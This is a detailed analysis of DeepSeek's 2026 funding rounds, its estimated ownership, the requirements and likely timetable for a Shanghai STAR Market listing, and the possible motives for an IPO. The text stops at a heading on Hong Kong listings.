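Talks on a second funding round began within about a month of the first round's closing. On 16 July a person close to DeepSeek told a Beijing reporter, in an article republished by 千龙网, that the second round had started and that the company had not decided whether to seek a STAR Market listing by the end of the year. On 15 July, Jiang (2026) reported in *China's DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* that the valuation under discussion was $70 billion. Other July reports put it at $71 billion (480 billion yuan) or $74 billion (500 billion yuan).

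These figures are close enough that they could come from different moments in one negotiation, or from different rounding. The best figure for August is 500 billion yuan, because both Bloomberg and the magazine Caijing gave it when the talks resumed, and Caijing specified that it was pre-money. It was about 42% above the first round's post-money valuation. With the 480 billion figure, the rise would be 37%, so Dina's July report of an increase of about 40% was roughly right. The much smaller rise of a fifth results only from starting with the mistaken 400 billion.

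DeepSeek then raised its funding target from 50 billion to 80 billion yuan, and later to about 100 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). Reuters' two sources named Tencent and CATL among the biggest investors. The size of each company's investment is not public, nor is any contribution from Liang.

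News outlets disagreed on 22 October about whether the funding round was complete. According to TechNode, the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed it, and Bloomberg also wrote that the company had raised the money. Reuters reported that the round would close in the coming days and that its terms could still change. Shanghai Securities News also expected it to be final within days, Global Times reported. Large private deals usually close in stages. Investors commit to an amount, sign the contracts and transfer the money, and the company then registers its new owners. One source may have counted the round as complete once the investors had committed, and another only once they had paid. The difference has little effect on the ownership table unless an investor withdrew.

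The valuation is a bigger gap. The reports of October give the size of the round but not a new price, and the 500 billion yuan dates from a plan to raise half as much. If DeepSeek kept that price, it sold:

100 ÷ (500 + 100) = 16.7%

At a valuation of 480 billion yuan before the new money, the stake sold would be 17.2%. If the 500 billion yuan figure already included the new money, the stake would be 20%. But investors had offered DeepSeek much more money than it first asked for, which usually lets a company raise its valuation. At 700 billion yuan before the new money, for example, the stake would be 12.5%.

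The figure of "about 10%" sometimes given for the stake sold fits the earlier plan much better. Raising 50 billion yuan at a valuation of 500 billion before the new money would have sold 9.1%, or 10% if the new money is mistakenly left out of the valuation. The figure is also close to the 8.8% that outsiders bought in June. It is too low for a round of 100 billion yuan, unless the valuation before the new money rose to about 900 billion.

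### An estimate of ownership in October

The estimates below assume that DeepSeek raised all 100 billion yuan by issuing new shares at a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan, and that nobody sold existing shares. The last column covers the sale of a stake between 12.5% and 20%.

| Holder | August 2026 | After the second round | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, in his own name | 31.0% | 25.8% | 24.8–27.1% |
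| Ningbo Cheng'en | 60.2% | 50.2% | 48.2–52.7% |
| First-round investors, through Chengli | 8.5% | 7.1% | 6.8–7.5% |
| National AI industry fund | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Second-round investors | – | 16.7% | 12.5–20% |

Liang's 31.0% is the only August figure taken directly from a document. The other August figures combine documents with reported amounts, and they agree closely with each other. The figures for after the second round all depend on the price, which could lie outside the range. The table puts all of the second round's money in its last row, including anything that Tencent, CATL or Liang added to an earlier holding.

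If Liang still owns about 84% of Cheng'en, his share of DeepSeek's value would now be about 68%. His control depends on how the new investors hold their stakes, and no report describes a change from the June terms. If their money went into partnerships that he manages, he would still control more than 99% of the votes. If they all received voting shares, he would control about 83%, above the two-thirds needed for the most important decisions.

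## What the rules require of a Shanghai listing

Based on public information, DeepSeek passes or could pass most of the tests for a STAR Market listing, and it does not clearly fail any test it cannot avoid. Timing is the harder problem. If CITIC Securities registered DeepSeek's pre-listing tutoring straight after 23 October 2026 and every later step took close to record time, the shares could start trading in the last days of March 2027. If each office took all the time the rules allow, trading would start around December 2027.

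The conditions and procedure come mainly from the CSRC's 2023 registration measures for IPOs. The Shanghai Stock Exchange adds numerical thresholds in its 2019 STAR Market listing rules. The exchange has since revised its rules, but mostly on corporate governance. Its April 2025 revision moved the supervisory board's duties to an audit committee, and a consultation announced in January 2026 covered the conduct of directors, managers and controlling shareholders. The thresholds below are from 2019, and neither the revision nor the consultation was intended to change them.

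### From limited company to first trading day

| Step | Official limit or usual length |
|---|---|
| Conversion to a joint-stock company | No limit; usually one to three months |
| Registration of tutoring | Five working days after the agreement |
| Tutoring | In principle at least three months |
| Check by the local CSRC office | 20 working days |
| Exchange's decision to accept the application | Five working days |
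| Exchange review and CSRC registration | Three months in total, not counting the company's answers |
| Company's answers to questions | Three months in total |
| Pricing, sale and first trading day | Within a year of registration; usually two to four weeks |

Only a joint-stock company, whose capital is divided into shares, can apply. On 10 September, 东方财富网 still gave DeepSeek's full name as that of a limited company. To convert, the owners turn the company's net assets into shares, adopt new articles of association and elect a board. The conversion can run alongside the tutoring, but it is awkward while new investors are still joining, so DeepSeek had a reason to close its second funding round first.

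During the tutoring period, the securities firm trains the directors, managers and main shareholders in securities law and helps fix weak accounting and controls. The period begins at registration, which requires a signed agreement. A person familiar with the matter said on 9 September that CITIC and DeepSeek had not yet signed one, according to 金融界.

Once DeepSeek applies, the company, Liang, the directors and CITIC are legally responsible for the contents of the application documents. When the exchange accepts the application, it publishes the audit report and a draft prospectus without a price. Outsiders would then see DeepSeek's audited accounts for the first time. The exchange next sends written questions and publishes them with the answers, leaving out state and commercial secrets. That exception could matter for DeepSeek because its choice of chips is politically sensitive.

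A listing committee considers the application next. If the exchange approves, it sends the application to the CSRC, which has 20 working days to register the offering or refuse. Under the registration measures, the exchange must also consult the CSRC during its own review about anything unusually sensitive or without precedent, and DeepSeek could be both. Early consultation might slow the review, or speed it up if the government wants the listing. After a refusal, a company must wait six months before applying again.

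The company can sell its shares at any time in the year after registration. Its underwriters, the firms that sell the shares, collect bids from fund managers, insurers and other institutions and use the bids to set the price. STAR Market rules also require the sponsor's own group to buy part of the offering and hold it for two years. For the largest offerings, that part is 2%, up to 1 billion yuan. The share price can move without limit in the first five days of trading.

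### Three years, counted from July 2023

An applicant must have operated continuously for at least three years. Under the registration measures, if a limited company converts into a joint-stock company at the book value of its net assets, the three years run from the limited company's founding. DeepSeek's legal entity dates from July 2023, so on that basis it reached three years in July 2026, within days of the first reports of its listing plans. If the owners revalued its assets upwards in the conversion, the count would start again.

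The same measures require a clean audit opinion on the last three years of accounts, and they count years by calendar months. On a literal reading, accounts ending on 30 June 2026 would fall a little short of three years, while accounts ending on 30 September would cover them. The closing date must be the end of a quarter, half-year or year, so 30 September is probably the earliest DeepSeek could safely use. That date is compatible with the reported plan to finish the statements by December.

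A prospectus can rely on audited figures for six months after their closing date, with an extension of up to three months in special cases. Accounts to 30 September 2026 would normally expire on 31 March 2027. If they expire during the review, the review stops until the company supplies newer ones.

An auditor must also give a clean opinion on DeepSeek's internal controls, the procedures that keep its records reliable. Outsiders can't judge whether the company would pass. Its controls may need a good deal of work, because it had no chief financial officer until 2026 at the earliest and High-Flyer paid its bills.

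### Profit, revenue and the fifth standard

A STAR Market applicant has to meet one of five financial standards. The revenue tests use the latest complete financial year, so the table shows DeepSeek's position on its 2025 and 2026 accounts. It uses unaudited revenue figures from press reports, which are about 48 million yuan for 2025 and 475 million for the first seven months of 2026.

| Standard | Expected market value, at least | Other conditions | On 2025 accounts | On 2026 accounts |
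|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion yuan | Two years of profit totalling 50 million yuan, or one year of profit with revenue of 100 million | Cannot be judged, but unlikely | Cannot be judged |
| Second | 1.5 billion yuan | Revenue of 200 million yuan; research spending of at least 15% of three years' revenue | Fails | Very probably passes |
| Third | 2 billion yuan | Revenue of 300 million yuan; operating cash inflow of 100 million over three years | Fails | Cannot be judged |
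| Fourth | 3 billion yuan | Revenue of 300 million yuan | Fails | Passes |
| Fifth | 4 billion yuan | No minimum revenue or profit; tests of technology, products and market | Probably passes | Probably passes |

DeepSeek's market value would be more than a hundred times every threshold, so the standards it can use depend on its revenue. If it applies before its 2026 accounts are ready, only the fifth standard is realistic. If it waits until about March 2027, it can use the easier fourth standard, which requires only audited revenue and a plausible valuation.

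The exchange wrote the fifth standard mainly for drug developers, because they can spend years on research before they sell anything. On 17 June 2026 the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, announced its extension to artificial intelligence, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026) introduced detailed tests for developers of large models. 杨 (2026), in *上半年IPO申报放量升温 科创赛道扩容与从严审核并行*, counted 49 STAR Market applications accepted in the first half of 2026. Seven used the fifth standard, all from biomedical or medical engineering companies. DeepSeek might be among the first model developers to use the standard, and reviewers tend to ask more questions when they have no earlier case to follow.

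Unprofitable companies can list more easily than they once could. According to 中国证券报 (2026), a Chinese securities newspaper, the STAR Market had 611 companies by 21 July 2026, and it had admitted 63 before they made a profit and 24 under the fifth standard. Unprofitable newcomers go into a separate growth tier.

DeepSeek must also show that it is the kind of science-based company the board is meant for. Artificial intelligence is on the exchange's list of eligible industries. The CSRC's 2024 draft of its science and technology tests requires research spending of at least 80 million yuan over three years or 5% of revenue, research staff of at least 10% of the workforce, and seven patents used in the main business. Software companies need no patents if they spend at least 10% of revenue on research. A fourth test, on revenue or its growth, does not apply to companies listing under the fifth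 standard, and DeepSeek's reported tenfold growth would meet it anyway. DeepSeek should meet the other tests easily, since it is a laboratory of about 300 people that trains large models.

### The tests for large-model companies

The exchange's Guideline No. 10 has no numerical minimums. It asks for evidence and leaves the judgement to reviewers.

DeepSeek's main business fits the rules' scope, which covers developing large models, selling access to them and building applications on them. An applicant must either show a clear technical advantage, with evidence such as its models' size, abilities and rankings in major evaluations over the past year, or be leading a national AI project. At least one of its models must be publicly available and in large-scale use when it applies. Reviewers may look at the number of users, recent use of the models by paying developers, and download rankings on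 AI community sites. DeepSeek is strong on nearly all of this, although its evaluation rankings could look less impressive if competitors release better models before it applies.

The company must hold the official approvals and registrations needed to offer its models to the public. DeepSeek already runs a public chatbot in China, so it presumably has them, but CITIC will have to check. The company must also have a prominent position in its industry. Under the exchange's explanation of the guideline, investment by experienced professional investors is an important factor in judging that position. A definition the exchange adopted in 2025 requires such an investor to have held at least 3% of the company, or 500 million yuan of its shares, for the two years before the application. This could be a weak point for DeepSeek, because nobody outside Liang's circle is known to have invested before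 June 2026. It is one factor among several, though, so it probably wouldn't cause the application to fail.

DeepSeek's commercial plans are harder to assess. The guideline requires a definite plan for making money and excludes companies whose prospects of doing so are clearly inadequate. DeepSeek has at least begun to charge more. It introduced new prices on 17 August, with off-peak use at half the peak rate, 东方财富网 reports. But it gives away the weights of its main models, so other companies can run them and sell access. The exchange will probably ask how much revenue DeepSeek loses as a result.

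The compliance test covers national security, privacy, intellectual property and, for business abroad, rules on exporting technology and data. A model developer must therefore explain where its training data came from. Public information is not enough to judge whether DeepSeek passes. The sponsor, lawyers and accountants must check the company's claims and state their conclusions, so CITIC cannot simply accept DeepSeek's account.

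### Control, key staff and High-Flyer

A STAR Market applicant's actual controller must not have changed in the last two years. DeepSeek easily meets this requirement because Liang controlled the company both before and after the stake in his own name grew in 2026.

The requirement for stable staff is more worrying. Under the registration measures, a STAR Market company's core technical personnel must be stable, with no major adverse change in two years. Competitors including ByteDance and Xiaomi have hired away some of DeepSeek's researchers, according to 金融界. Whether DeepSeek meets the requirement depends on whom it names as core technical staff and how much the departures affected its work. Companies usually name only a few people, often the heads of research teams. If one of them had left, DeepSeek might only need to explain the departure, especially if it kept releasing new models on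 schedule, but several departures would be difficult. DeepSeek's plan to recruit about 150 people helps with its workload but does not satisfy this requirement.

The company must also have its own assets, staff, finances and management, separate from the controller's other businesses. Those businesses must not compete with it in a seriously harmful way. High-Flyer probably meets the competition rule, because a hedge fund earns its money from investing rather than selling language models. It is less clear whether DeepSeek is separate enough from High-Flyer, because public records do not show who now owns the processors in High-Flyer's cluster or what DeepSeek pays to use them.

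These arrangements are related-party transactions, meaning deals between a company and people or businesses tied to it. They are legal, but the prospectus must disclose them, and they must not be unfair or leave the company dependent on its controller. If High-Flyer let DeepSeek use its processors for free, DeepSeek's past costs would look too low. If DeepSeek paid too much, money would have moved from a company with outside shareholders to one that Liang owns with others.

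DeepSeek could settle most of this before it applies by buying the equipment at an independent valuation or leasing it at a market price. Two rounds of new funding give it the money to do so, and the chips High-Flyer bought in 2021 matter less every year. It is too early to judge whether DeepSeek would pass the test, but the test looks more likely to delay the listing than to prevent it. The exchange's April 2026 revision of its conduct rules also tightened supervision of controllers after a listing, so a temporary arrangement would not be enough.

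### Tracing the shareholders

CSRC guidance from 2021 requires an applicant to identify its shareholders and confirm that none holds shares secretly for someone else or is legally barred from owning them. Where shares are held through several layers of companies and partnerships and the price looks odd, the sponsor must trace them to their final owners. Tencent and most of the other outsiders hold their interests through one of Liang's partnerships, and some of these investors have other funds behind them. 东方财富网 names Ningbo Cheng'en as that partnership, but Korrun's announcements show its money going to Hangzhou Chengli. A prospectus would have to state each owner's stake in both entities.

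金融界 lists more investors in the second round, including Boyu Capital, CPE, state-owned investors from the city of Hefei, and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC. CPE grew out of CITIC's private equity business, so CITIC Securities would need to disclose any interest it still has in CPE. Tracing large, established investors like these is laborious but routine, and nothing public suggests that DeepSeek would fail this check.

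The price Liang paid could be more troublesome. The ownership figures from August are consistent with his having bought a third of DeepSeek for 20 billion yuan. At the outside investors' price, that third was worth about 107 billion, so the discount would have been 87 billion. CSRC accounting guidance treats cheap shares issued to a controller who works for the company as pay, to the extent that they exceed his previous percentage. If Liang already had an 84% interest, the excess would be the remaining 16%:

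16% × 87 billion yuan = about 14 billion yuan

DeepSeek would have to record this as an expense. No cash would leave the company, but with revenue in the hundreds of millions, it would certainly show a loss for the year. The calculation depends on how Liang acquired the shares, which is unknown, but it shows why auditors might need longer than the company hopes.

### Who could sell, and when

The basic lock-up for a controlling shareholder and actual controller is 36 months from the first day of trading. If the company is unprofitable when it lists, the STAR Market listing rules extend the lock-up to three complete financial years, unless the company becomes profitable sooner, and limit their sales in each of the next two years to 2% of the company. For a listing in 2027, the three complete years would be 2028, 2029 and 2030.

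Investors who became shareholders in the 12 months before the application must hold their shares for 36 months after acquiring them. Other existing shareholders must normally wait one year after the listing to sell. The national AI fund appeared in DeepSeek's company record on 15 July 2026, according to 东方财富网. If DeepSeek applies before 15 July 2027, the fund cannot sell until July 2029. Investors who bought shares directly in the second round could not sell until about October 2029.

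The first-round investors in Chengli would probably have to wait longer to sell. Liang controls the partnership, so the exchange would likely treat its shares like his own and lock them for at least three years from the listing. The reported promise not to sell for five years would bind them until 2031 in either case. DeepSeek can comply with all these rules by having its shareholders sign the required undertakings.

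### The size of the sale and extra votes

A STAR Market company must normally sell at least 25% of its enlarged share capital to the public, or 10% if that capital exceeds 400 million yuan. Share capital is the total face value of the shares, usually one yuan each, not their market value. DeepSeek's registered capital was only 10 million yuan in 2023. But when it converts into a joint-stock company, it can turn part of its net assets into several hundred million shares and qualify for the lower minimum.

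This matters because of the company's valuation. If the second round valued DeepSeek at 600 billion yuan including the new money, and it sold shares in the IPO at the same price, the smallest offering would raise:

600 billion × 10 ÷ 90 = about 67 billion yuan

At the 25% minimum, the figure would be 200 billion. So DeepSeek can meet the rule, but even at the lower minimum it would have to raise an enormous sum only months after raising 100 billion privately. It could reduce the sum by lowering the share price, but that would dilute existing holders by the same percentage for less money.

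DeepSeek could also give some shareholders special shares with extra votes. The STAR Market allows this if a company expects to be worth at least 10 billion yuan, or 5 billion with revenue of 500 million. Holders of the special shares must be directors who have made a major contribution to the company, and must together own at least 10% of its voting shares. Each special share can carry up to ten votes, but ordinary shareholders must keep at least 10% of all votes. On some matters, including mergers, changes to the articles and the choice of auditor, a special share carries only one vote.

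Liang and DeepSeek would qualify on these points, and he has the votes to adopt the structure. He would have to do so before the IPO, because a company that lists without special shares cannot create them later. No report says he intends to adopt the structure. It is rare in Shanghai, where ten of the 611 STAR Market companies had it in July 2026, according to 中国证券报.

### Could the shares trade early in 2027?

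The exchange can review an application in private before the company formally submits it. A 2025 draft of the rules offers this pre-review to companies that could suffer serious harm from early disclosure of their technology or listing plans. The company's sponsor submits nearly the same documents as in a formal application, and the exchange asks questions in the usual way. According to the exchange's explanation of the draft, the process and its results stay confidential, and a favourable result does not count as advance approval.

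DeepSeek could argue that it has technical secrets to protect, although its listing plans are already widely known. It is not known whether the company has applied for a pre-review, and the exchange would not announce an application. A pre-review would not shorten the three months of tutoring, but it could make the public review much faster because CITIC would already have answered the hardest questions.

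The faster timetable below assumes that DeepSeek registers on Monday 26 October 2026, since no report up to 23 October mentions a registration. It allows a week for the local CSRC check, 45 days from acceptance to trading (about what SMIC needed in 2020), and an extra week for the lunar new year. The slower timetable assumes that DeepSeek waits for its 2026 accounts and that everyone uses the full time allowed.

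| Step | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| CITIC registers the tutoring | 26 October 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Three-month minimum ends | 26 January 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Audited accounts ready | December 2026, to 30 September | End of March 2027, to 31 December |
| Local CSRC check ends | 2 February | 30 April |
| DeepSeek applies | 3 February | 6 May |
| Exchange accepts the application | 4 February | 13 May |
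| CSRC registers the offering | Mid-March | 13 November |
| First trading day | About 29 March 2027 | Mid-December 2027 |

The faster timetable allows almost no delay. DeepSeek's accounts would expire two days after the first trading day. The company would also have to list under the fifth standard, so the exchange would have to apply a nearly untested guideline at close to record speed. The conversion, the audit and any purchase of High-Flyer's equipment would have to be finished by January. A listing in early 2027, which the Wall Street Journal's sources hoped for, is therefore possible but unlikely.

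The date could be earlier if CITIC registered in mid-September without any news outlet noticing, which would allow an application just before the end of the year and trading from about mid-February. The CSRC could also shorten the tutoring, since the three-month minimum applies only "in principle".

A date between the two timetables seems most likely. If CITIC registered by the end of November and DeepSeek applied in April under the fourth standard, with its 2026 revenue audited, the three months of official review and another month or two for DeepSeek's answers would end in August or September. The shares could then start trading in September or October 2027. The listing could come even later than the slower timetable, because on-site inspections and special checks don't count toward the three months, and DeepSeek could decide to wait for a better market.

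## The reasons given for listing and the figures behind them

People familiar with the IPO plan have attributed one motive to Liang, keeping his researchers. He hopes to use the proceeds to fund more attractive share incentives, according to 鞭牛士Bianews's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导* (2026), an account of the Reuters report of 9 September. Two other possible motives are paying for computing and giving investors a way to sell. The evidence for these comes mostly from what DeepSeek is building and what its investors agreed to. Its running losses give it little reason to list, because they are tiny compared with the money it has raised privately.

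### Staff and the price of an option

Suppose that Reed, the invented company in the earlier example, gave an engineer the right to buy 10,000 shares at 6 yuan each. Once the shares trade at 10 yuan, the engineer can buy them, sell them and make a profit of 40,000 yuan. Until an outsider has bought shares, the engineer has nobody to sell to and nobody knows whether a share is worth 10 yuan or 3, so the right to buy them is harder to value than a salary offer from a rival.

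DeepSeek's staff were in that position until June 2026, and rivals offered high pay. 金融界 reports that Luo Fuli, a core contributor to the V3 model, went to Xiaomi for about 10 million yuan a year. Guo Daya, a core researcher on the R1 model, went to ByteDance for a package of nearly 100 million yuan, and Wang Bingxuan, a main author of DeepSeek's first large model, went to Tencent. 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 model, published in late April, marks ten of its nearly 300 authors, about one in thirty, as having left. With so few departures, the damage depends mainly on which people left.

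The first private round gave the options a price. DeepSeek also created a new pool of options on 5% of the company, worth about 17.5 billion yuan at the first-round price, 动察Beating reports. Spread evenly over about 300 people, that would be 58 million yuan each. But this is the value of the shares, which staff must pay to acquire. If they pay the first-round price, they gain only the rise in the share price between the two rounds. On 动察Beating's figures, DeepSeek was worth about 418.5 billion yuan after the first round, counting the new options, and 500 billion before the second, a rise of about a fifth, or roughly 11 million yuan per person. Korrun's filing implies a lower first-round valuation, which would make the gain larger. The exercise price is not public, and senior researchers presumably hold far more options than the average.

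The private rounds have already achieved part of what Liang reportedly wants from an IPO. A listing would add many more buyers, so staff could eventually sell their shares. Reuters' sources spoke of the proceeds, which is a little puzzling because granting options costs a company no cash. The proceeds could pay for salaries and bonuses, but a researcher who already holds options would probably care more about the public share price.

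DeepSeek is also growing quickly. In June it said it was trying to at least double the size of every department. According to 金融界, the 150 or so engineering jobs it advertised in September were all for building and running large computer systems, and none was in AI research. These hires would not replace the people who left for ByteDance or Tencent, but they too will want to know what their share options are worth.

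### The leaked transcript

A transcript of Liang talking to investors spread online on 22 July. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026) describes it as a 42-page PDF made from a recording of 3 hours and 44 minutes dated 20 May. Speech-recognition software produced the text and an AI system tidied it up. The text does not distinguish the speakers, and a note in the file warns that some names and numbers may be wrong. 姚 found neither the original audio nor any public confirmation from Liang or DeepSeek.

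The best evidence for the leaked transcript comes from 李 and 温 (2026). In *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, they report that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the contents and confirmed that the meeting took place in May. DeepSeek did not answer their questions. Bloomberg had also reported on 22 May, two months before the leak, that DeepSeek's managers were telling investors they would put research ahead of short-term commercialisation. A forger could have drawn on that report, but would have had little need to write 42 pages. The gist of the transcript is probably right, but any single number in it could be a transcription error.

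It is less clear how much the leak affected DeepSeek's plans. Bloomberg's sources said Liang's displeasure was one reason for the July pause in fundraising, according to DoNews's *消息梁文锋对闭门谈话纪要外泄不满* (2026). When rumours spread that IPO preparations might stop as well, a DeepSeek insider told Sina Tech that they were "not credible" and that most outside reports were false or guesswork, according to 新浪财经's *交流会纪要外泄影响DeepSeek融资？* (2026). The insider did not specifically deny that the transcript was genuine.

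*梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026) places Liang's closed-door meeting with investors in the period when DeepSeek was starting its second funding round and preparing an IPO. But if the meeting took place on 20 May, Liang was speaking to investors in the first round, nearly eight weeks before the first reports of a listing plan. The transcript is therefore evidence of his priorities, not his explanation of the IPO.

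Those priorities allow for a listing but give little reason for one. In extracts published by 凤凰网科技 as *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang says the company did not start out intending to list, and that its first few dozen employees would not have joined if they had been thinking of a listing. He says the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can, and that products are by-products of that work. He expects to keep releasing even the strongest models openly.

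But he also says the company can balance pure research against the demands of the capital market. According to 李 and 温, he thought that in the worst case DeepSeek could support a listed company just by selling access to its models through an API, which lets customers' software use them.

Liang's remarks at an investor meeting in May somewhat weaken the staffing motive that Reuters reported. He called the team's stability the one thing he could not compromise on, but added that the first round had already removed much of the risk, according to elsewhere别处发生's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of remarks from the meeting. Reuters' sources still described heavy poaching in September, so either Liang was too optimistic or competitors later raised their offers.

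### Computing costs

In May DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series processors, most of it newly delivered, according to the transcript. Liang says that 50 billion yuan, roughly the whole first round, would not have been enough to train a model as large as the world's largest. That would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 series, with nothing left over for research.

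DeepSeek plans to build a gigawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT processors, 动察Beating reports. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. At the transcript's rate of four Huawei processors to one of Nvidia's, the site would match about 40,000 GB300s, or four-fifths of what Liang said a model of the largest size needed. In April DeepSeek began advertising for data-centre managers in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, which supports the existence of the project, but the number of processors comes only from press reports.

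The supply of processors may limit this plan more than money does. Huawei could at first supply only about 16,000 of them, a tenth of the total, and it had raised the price. The IPO proceeds can't get DeepSeek the rest before Huawei makes them, although DeepSeek might use some of the money to pay in advance and reserve processors from later production.

Costs should keep rising after the first data centre opens. An industry analyst quoted by Shanghai Securities News believes DeepSeek is training a model with more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The analyst expects most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027, and spending on computing could rise several times over, Global Times reports. This is one person's forecast, but DeepSeek would also have to replace hardware that wears out or becomes uneconomic. According to 凤凰网科技, Liang would write off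 Nvidia's processors over five years and Huawei's over three at most. On that basis, 100 billion yuan of Huawei processors would add about 33 billion yuan a year to DeepSeek's costs and need replacing from about 2030.

DeepSeek might also design its own processors, but this is a weak reason to raise a large sum, because Liang says in the transcript that he hopes to avoid it if he can buy them at a reasonable price.

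### Revenue, prices and losses

DeepSeek's annualised revenue had reached $1 billion by September, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. A few months earlier, the figure was just under $500 million. Annualised revenue scales up a recent period's revenue to a full year, so a company that takes in $83 million in one month can report about $1 billion, even if it earned almost nothing in the previous eleven.

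The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* gives actual revenue of $70.7 million for the first seven months of 2026. The July figure of $500 million in annualised revenue equals about $42 million a month, and two such months would have exceeded the seven-month total. The July figure must therefore come from one exceptional month or an even shorter period, unless the company counted revenue differently.

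Price increases could account for all of the growth since then. By early August DeepSeek had announced its second increase in a row, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). 张 reports in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资* that its API prices rose by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5 that month. If usage had not changed, the smallest of these increases would have raised annualised revenue from $435 million to $1 billion. If the average increase was larger, usage must have fallen or moved to the cheaper off-peak hours. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had lost no customers, which may be true even if some of them used it less.

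How expensive DeepSeek looks depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. The second round valued the company at about 615.5 billion yuan including the new money, according to 红星资本局's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026). That is 10 billion yuan more than the reported pre-money valuation of 500 billion plus the 105.5 billion raised, but the gap hardly affects the ratios below, which use an exchange rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

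| Revenue figure | Yuan a year | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | 48 million | About 13,000 |
| January to July 2026, scaled to 12 months | 814 million | About 760 |
| Annualised, July 2026 | Nearly 3.4 billion | More than 180 |
| Annualised, September 2026 | 6.7 billion | About 92 |

Even the lowest ratio assumes rapid growth. If the stock market values DeepSeek at ten times its revenue, that revenue will have to reach about 62 billion yuan, nine times the September rate, just for second-round investors to break even. Liang expects model developers to earn only a minor part of the AI industry's profits, according to the transcript, which gives those investors little reassurance.

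DeepSeek's existing business is nevertheless very profitable before research costs. 张 reports that its API had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, meaning that running the models took about 17% of the revenue. Liang's comments in the transcript imply nearly the same margin. He says DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of equipment in ten months. Over a five-year life, the equipment would bring in six times what it cost, so the cost would be a sixth of revenue and the margin about 83%. The two figures come from separate leaks, although both may go back to the same company presentation.

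DeepSeek made a net loss of 715 million yuan in those seven months, according to 动察Beating. Since nearly all its revenue comes from the API, the margin left about 394 million yuan to cover other costs, which must have totaled about 1.1 billion. Research probably accounts for most of those costs, because more than 70% of DeepSeek's computing power goes to training new models. The popular chatbot brings in no revenue because it is free and carries no advertising.

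At that rate of loss, about 1.2 billion yuan a year, 150 billion yuan would last more than a century, but DeepSeek doesn't plan to spend at that rate. Equipment purchases use cash immediately but are counted in the loss gradually, and the accounts may also leave out help from High-Flyer. In the transcript, Liang says he expects cash flow to turn positive at about $1 billion of AI revenue, which DeepSeek has now reached on the annualised measure. Without the new data centre, it might need almost no outside money.

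### What locked-in investors would gain

Even after an IPO, the private investors could not sell their shares until their lock-ups end in 2029 or 2031. In the meantime, the listing would give them a market price to use in their own accounts and a reasonable expectation of finding buyers later. Without a listing, they might find no buyers when the five-year lock-up ends.

The first-round investors may also have a reason to prefer a 2027 listing. If DeepSeek lists that year while still unprofitable, the official lock-up on their partnership would probably end in December 2030, a few months before their own promise expires. A 2028 listing would keep them locked in until the end of 2031, unless DeepSeek became profitable sooner. In both cases, the rules would limit sales for another two years after the lock-up ends.

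Investors were already doing paperwork for a listing during the second round. 鲍 reports in *报道：DeepSeek完成1000亿元融资 宁德时代和腾讯参投* that from late September the securities firm checked investors' backgrounds and asked some funds created only to buy DeepSeek shares to register as blind pools, meaning funds not tied to one named investment. Each fund would then count as one shareholder, whereas counting the people behind it individually could push DeepSeek over the 200-shareholder limit that applies before an IPO. Investors would have had little reason to do this if they thought the IPO was only a sales pitch.

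### Why list after raising 150 billion yuan?

The two private rounds raised about 156 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang himself. That sum is the main objection to every reason for listing that depends on DeepSeek needing money.

Even that may not be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, about four times as much, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek已融资1000亿元* (2026). The processors also have a short life, so DeepSeek will have to keep buying them. For now, the shortage at Huawei weakens the case that DeepSeek needs more money. An IPO in 2027 makes more sense as a way to pay for the next data centre than for the one in Ulanqab.

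The staff motive has the most direct evidence, since Reuters' sources attributed it to Liang, but DeepSeek could address it without an IPO by using its private funding to buy shares back from employees. Buying 1% of the company would cost about 6 billion yuan, or 4% of what it has raised. DeepSeek would, however, have to set the price itself and spend money it wants for processors, whereas on the stock market other investors would pay for the shares.

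Neither reply explains why DeepSeek is hurrying to list. 智东西's *DeepSeek千亿融资名单曝光* (2026) cites a 30 October report by The Information that DeepSeek doubled the size of its second round partway through because Nvidia's best processors were getting more expensive and because it wanted protection against an AI bubble. The second reason could apply equally to an IPO. A company that fears a fall in AI valuations should sell shares while they are high, even if it doesn't need the money yet. Nobody has reported that Liang made this argument about the listing, but it fits the timing better than the other motives. It would also give DeepSeek a reason to apply under the untested fifth standard instead of waiting for its 2026 accounts.

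## What other Chinese technology listings show

The two Chinese language model developers that went public in January 2026, Zhipu and MiniMax, both listed in Hong Kong, and a third, Moonshot, plans to list there too. The closest precedents for DeepSeek's reported plan are therefore a robot maker and two chip designers, which began trading on the STAR Market 11 to 13 months after starting pre-listing tutoring. At that pace, if DeepSeek began tutoring in late October 2026, it would start trading in the autumn of 2027.

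### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

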